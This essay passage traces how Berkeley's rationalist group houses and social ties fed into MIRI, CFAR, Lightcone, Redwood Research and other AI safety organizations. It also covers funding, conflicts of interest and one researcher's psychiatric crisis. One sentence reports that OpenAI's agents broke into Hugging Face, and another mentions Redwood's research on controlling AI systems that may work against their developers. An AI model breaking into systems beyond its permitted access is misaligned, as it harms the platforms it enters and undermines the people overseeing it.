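In December 2025, the lead organizer of New York's annual winter gathering made a similar argument about Lighthaven, a conference venue that rationalists run in Berkeley. The organizer described a typical visitor who attends a conference there, talks late into the night with brilliant strangers and decides to move to Berkeley. After moving, the visitor discovers that half of the new friends live in places like Austin or Seattle, and that nobody provides dinner anymore. The organizer often worked at Lighthaven, had nothing against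 it, and agreed that Berkeley had more rationalists than anywhere else.

The organizer had once been just as enchanted by a gathering in New York, but noticed that the best conversations there were with people from Boston, and so moved to Boston. The organizer advised others who were thinking of moving to ask where the people they had enjoyed talking to lived. One person who had moved from New York to Berkeley was thriving there more than in any other city, but had heard that newcomers who didn't come for a job in the community could take years to find their place.

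## How far did the Berkeley community shape later AI safety organizations?

MIRI and CFAR, which shared a floor of a downtown building from 2013, were two of the first places where a newcomer could find such a job. Several of the people who ran them had come through LessWrong, the Singularity Institute's house or its summer camps. The AI safety organizations that opened in Berkeley later have weaker links to the community, and some might exist even without the meetups there.

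### CFAR and MIRI

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith founded CFAR. Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, says they set it up between 2011 and 2012, and the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry, *Center for Applied Rationality*, gives 2012. Salamon had recruited the institute's fellows in 2009 and taught at its boot camp in 2011. CFAR's workshops directly continued the work begun at the institute's camps.

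Her cofounders had weaker ties to the institute's house. Galef came from New York. Critch described his interest as partly professional, since as an academic he already went to conferences and seminars on how the mind works. He said the workshops drew on data from earlier workshops and on the research tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who documented many of the biases LessWrong's readers discussed. He mentioned LessWrong only at the end, as part of a growing social movement that he thought was good.

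Mike Blume connects CFAR to the house more closely than any of these three. He was one of the first fellows, and in July 2022 he sat on CFAR's three-member board with Salamon and Jesse Liptrap.

The community supplied some of the people who turned MIRI from a small institute with a houseful of volunteers into a research organization with an office. By 2013, MIRI's deputy director, Louie Helm, had lived in the Santa Clara house, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had taught at the boot camp. The institute is nine years older than LessWrong, so the meetups and group houses could not have helped create it.

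### LessWrong and Lighthaven

The team that revived LessWrong is the other strong case. Oliver Habryka and Vaniver, who had both been active in the community, worked on the revival, and the team later became the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone says it helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, build a process that distributed more than $80 million in five years. It has also let young projects use its legal status to accept donations.

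Its most visible project is Lighthaven, the conference campus in Berkeley. *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* announced that the team had finished renovating seven buildings there. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* counts five buildings and identifies part of the complex as the former Rose Garden Inn. The campus has about 30,000 square feet, more than five times as much as Highgarden, the New York group's house.

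In 2025, the Lighthaven campus cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million in rent. Lightcone covered the remaining $400,000 with donations. It also used donations to spend $1.7 million on LessWrong and its other projects and to pay $1 million in interest deferred from the year before, for a total of $3.1 million in donated money.

Lightcone Infrastructure warned that it would probably shut down and start selling the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. One donation site lists $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, which is above that threshold but below the $2 million goal.

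Lighthaven was still open in September 2026. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going to an event there with a friend for "anthropology", their code for doing something disturbing. She wrote it for a series about bad vibes in the tech industry and clearly disliked the place, but her visit is good evidence that people were using it.

### Redwood Research and METR

Redwood Research, which studies how developers can stay in control of AI systems that may be working against them, opened in Berkeley in 2021. One of its founders, Buck Shlegeris, had worked at MIRI. This connects Redwood only partially to the early community, which had helped to staff MIRI, because Shlegeris came through MIRI years after the first meetups and houses.

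Redwood also depends on a large donor. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). By then it was well known enough to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has a weaker link to the Berkeley community. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after working at OpenAI. Christiano knew people in the community well, but METR's origins have more to do with the AI companies and their models than with the meetups.

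### Recruits, rooms and ideas

Even where the same people were in both the community and the later organizations, the community could have helped in different ways. It could have found recruits, housed them while they changed careers, or persuaded them that the work mattered before anyone offered them a job.

Recruiting is fairly easy to document. In October 2021, a commenter on LessWrong guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon answered that this had been true for the past few years but no longer was. Neither said how many people MIRI had hired this way, and it isn't clear what 60% of an organization's purpose means. But Salamon had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since CFAR presented itself as a place to learn to reason. A former employee who worked full-time at CFAR from 2014 to 2016 remembered a heavy focus on workshops and similar programs, so the emphasis on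 hiring may have come later, though those programs included a summer fellowship for MIRI.

Blume is the best example of what free housing could do. He learned to program during his year living rent-free in the institute's house. He could have learned elsewhere, but probably not while living with people who also wanted him to work on existential risk. Without the house, a student with no income would have had to get a job before finding out whether he could be useful.

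Later programs offer much the same terms that the institute offered its fellows in 2009, but don't require participants to live with the staff. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists ways into AI research for people outside universities and AI companies. The programs take open applications and are free, cover costs or pay a stipend. Most say that applicants don't need a doctorate or published machine learning research.

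Shared assumptions about AI are harder to trace to a particular city. The researcher Jessica Taylor had job offers from Google and MIRI just after finishing a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she recalled joining MIRI in 2015 for less money because she thought AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was probably much more important than her work at Google would be. She also wanted to work with people who organized their decisions around the Sequences.

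Taylor had reached several of the same ideas as MIRI's researchers before joining them. One was that it is rational to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills two boxes according to what it expects you to take. Some of her best work at MIRI was on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The community had published enough of its thinking for someone who already agreed to find it, and a website can do that for readers anywhere.

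Lightcone makes the much larger claim that ideas from LessWrong heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. It made the claim while asking for donations, and such influence is hard to measure. If the claim is even roughly right, most of the influence must have spread through reading, since very few of those leaders can have lived in a Berkeley group house.

### A shared house and a $30 million grant

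The clearest example of personal trust comes from a later household with a different history. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit in San Francisco. Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons after OpenAI's staff had reviewed them. It disclosed at the end that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

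Six years after asking the Singularity Institute's staff why they had so little to show for their work, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He and one other member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

This was not one of the houses of 2010 to 2013. Open Philanthropy did not say where it was or when the three men had moved in, and both organizations were in San Francisco. But it is an example of how a home, a job and a large sum of money could all depend on the same few people. Amodei and Christiano's work as advisers most resembles hiring through personal trust, although they could have become advisers before they became housemates.

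The advisers' opinions mattered to the decision. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organization that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the research, and employed some of the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, the London AI company, fitted that description best, a judgment it based "in large part" on its technical advisers' views. At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted safety organizations and other AI laboratories, but did not mention anyone stepping aside because of a personal connection.

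Open Philanthropy had reasons for its grant to OpenAI that were unrelated to living arrangements. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger partnership. But Open Philanthropy counted the existing relationships between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make it easier to talk.

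This is one of the few grants for which outsiders can see such details. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organization generally stopped publishing disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on people's privacy. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. Its decision makers still considered relationships before approving any grant, which may have been a sensible safeguard, but outsiders now can't tell whether the 2017 household was unusual.

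### Donors, the university and the AI companies

A simpler explanation for the growth of these organizations is that rich people began to fund them. By June 2022, according to *Center for Applied Rationality*, Open Philanthropy had given CFAR more than $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000. Open Philanthropy gave about two-thirds of that money.

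MIRI also grew with Open Philanthropy's help. Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). It was not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than others, and found the technical quality of the work difficult to judge. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the size of its grant to OpenAI. The $1.25 million a year was about two and a half times MIRI's total annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011.

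Donations explain how these organizations could afford to hire, but not why they were in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's office was in San Francisco, and it also funded research in Oxford. Donors were also not entirely separate from the community. Karnofsky had argued with people at the Singularity Institute for years before he directed large grants to AI safety, and their arguments may have influenced him even when he rejected their plans.

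The University of California better explains why some of the others were in Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had taught there for decades, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI on its campus in 2016. He could have done so even if the rationalists had all stayed in New York. MIRI also wanted to be near the university's logicians, at least by 2013. CFAR, which taught workshops, and Lightcone, which ran a website, had less need for a university.

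AI companies drew researchers to the Bay Area, and Taylor's offer from Google shows that safety organizations had to compete with them for staff. Proximity to these companies can explain a cluster in the region, but probably not the choice of Berkeley, since Google is in Mountain View and OpenAI is in San Francisco. The most convincing explanation for why CFAR and the LessWrong team chose Berkeley is that their colleagues and friends already lived there.

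Friendships in Berkeley may matter less to the field's future growth, and money from AI companies may matter more. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two of these companies going public.

### Oxford and London

AI safety work also grew in two English cities where group houses played a much smaller part. In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, four years before LessWrong. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was funding the institute and considered it part of the "risk-focused AI community" that the funder hoped to connect with OpenAI. Because a university had given these researchers salaries, offices and academic standing, they did not need to live together to get started.

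The comparison is imperfect because the institute sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years, so Oxford's researchers and Berkeley's rationalists shared some readers from the beginning. The Centre for Effective Altruism also housed interns in Oxford. But few people would describe the institute as the product of a group house.

Being part of a university also had a drawback. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) recounts that on April 16, 2024, the institute's website was replaced by a plain page and a four-paragraph statement that it had closed. The faculty it belonged to had earlier stopped it from hiring and raising money. MIRI and Lightcone have often been short of money, but neither belongs to a university faculty that could close it.

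London is a stronger test because it had many LessWrong readers, but their 2013 plan for shared houses failed. DeepMind, founded there in 2010, found the investors and excellent researchers it needed without rationalist housing. It employed people to work on safety, and Open Philanthropy came to consider it one of the two most important AI companies.

These cases make it hard to argue that AI safety needed Berkeley's group houses, but they are better evidence about research inside a university or a rich company than about an organization like the early MIRI, which had the backing of neither. Its fellows were mostly students or people without jobs, and it could house them more easily than it could pay them a salary.

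### Work, friends and home

Living among colleagues also had disadvantages, which Taylor wrote about publicly in October 2021, four years after leaving MIRI. Zoe Curzi had just described her experience at Leverage, the research group whose staff lived, worked and dated together. A commenter had said that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such problems. Taylor thought this was "definitely false" and argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

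Most of her social life was within the community. She spent much of that time "debugging", members' term for conversations in which one person helps another find and fix the psychological causes of a problem. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in debugging. She said there was relatively little separation between work and life, which had advantages and disadvantages. She also said that she and others grew distant from old friends and family who did not understand why the work seemed so important.

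In 2017, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon. MIRI became secretive. Taylor recalled that its researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, and had to discuss their projects with an executive who could connect them with anyone doing similar work. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion among rationalists could make it arrive sooner.

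That October she had a psychotic break while she was using psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. At one point she believed she had destroyed parts of the world with her mind. She asked whether this was so surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think a blog post could do that too.

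Taylor knew of at least three other people in the circle around MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric hospitals. She admitted that not all of them were employees, which made it hard to hold either organization responsible. CFAR in particular had no clear boundary, since it invited different people to different events and included outsiders in many conversations. This also makes it hard to say how unusual the number was. Counting Taylor, four people would be 8% of a circle of 50 but less than 1% of a circle of 500.

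Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out something important. He thought most or all of the people in the cluster had been involved with a group around Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, or with another group he considered its offshoot. In Alexander's account, Vassar's circle encouraged people to distrust institutions, including MIRI and CFAR, and to take drugs. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to be concerned about Taylor instead of treating her talk of demons as reasonable, though he acknowledged that as a psychiatrist he was "obviously biased".

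Alexander then talked with Vassar, who disagreed, and added an update. The two agreed that several related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unintentionally started some of the ideas, but accepted that he might not have been a central member. Vassar continued to deny it.

Taylor also pointed out that people had mocked Leverage for believing that one person could plant harmful things in another's mind, but were now saying that Vassar could cause a breakdown by talking to someone. Alexander agreed that this inconsistency was "very awkward". He was reluctant to say that an adult could not judge an idea for themselves, but thought that anyone who believes cults exist has to admit that reasoning sometimes fails.

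Alexander's explanation shifts blame away from MIRI's management, but not from the community. He wrote that Vassar's group had recruited from the social network around MIRI and CFAR. A researcher at an ordinary company would be much less likely to spend evenings with its former president, hear that the company was corrupt, and live with someone who knew everyone involved. Ozy Brennan later found the same overlap of work, home and friendship at Leverage.

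LessWrong's readers preferred Alexander's account. Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards*, her reply that December, that her post had fallen from above 200 points to 61 since his comment, while the comment had reached 382. The votes show whom readers believed or liked, and many of those readers knew the people involved.

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, was more sympathetic than some of her other critics. He wrote that he valued her research and thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt that she had misunderstood him. She had said he often talked about a plan to save the world, in which a limited AI would design the technology for copying a human mind. He said this was only his best concrete idea, that he was not very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He also worried that a former employer's response to criticism might discourage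 other people from speaking.

A pseudonymous writer, apparently a former insider, claimed that junior staff at CFAR could hardly avoid debugging sessions with their leaders. A man who worked there full-time from 2015 to 2018, and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, recalled fewer than five such sessions with anyone junior to him. He also said his friendships outside the community had grown stronger while he was there. But he agreed that CFAR blurred the line between workshops, afterparties and reunions, and thought it was ten times more likely than an ordinary startup to leave people unsure which rules applied.

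A second employee, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, said the description did not match his experience at all and that several of the claims were false. He said he had always been able to refuse a session with Salamon and that, as far as he knew, no CFAR employee had suffered a psychotic episode during or after their time there. He also said the term "rank and file" was misleading because CFAR had never had more than 10 or 11 employees.

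A powerful friend can be hard to refuse even in an organization with ten employees, so small size doesn't settle the question. The workshop manager acknowledged that his secure position might have spared him pressure that junior colleagues felt. Both men were still on reasonable terms with CFAR, and the second was still somewhat involved.

Taylor wrote that she was not sad to have gone to MIRI instead of Google or a university, and that she had no reason to think either would have been better for her intellectually or for her career.

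### A field of its own

Other critics were more concerned with how talking mostly to each other affects researchers' work than with harm to individuals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities. By doing so, they avoided some of academia's bad habits but may have lost some of its strengths.

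A reader of Transformer thought the article lacked balance. The reader said that most participants in MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers, publish at a major conference, and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The reader thought participants who don't publish at a major conference often do work that academics find uninteresting. That answers the charge that the field avoids outside review, but reviewers can accept a paper without questioning why its authors chose the problem.

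The most detailed study of the field's culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, some of them at Princeton CITP, a center for technology policy. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's moral beliefs and factual claims support each other, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can judge the claims.

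Ahmed and colleagues published the study in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) explains in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors believed the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. The study was therefore part of a critical project, though it was also meant to describe the community closely.

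*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four things that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Shared houses and local meetups are not among them. The paper opens with an imaginary American student who joins a campus group, reads about AI on web forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In 2009, Blume also began by reading Yudkowsky's essays online, but he had to move into a house in Santa Clara to take part.
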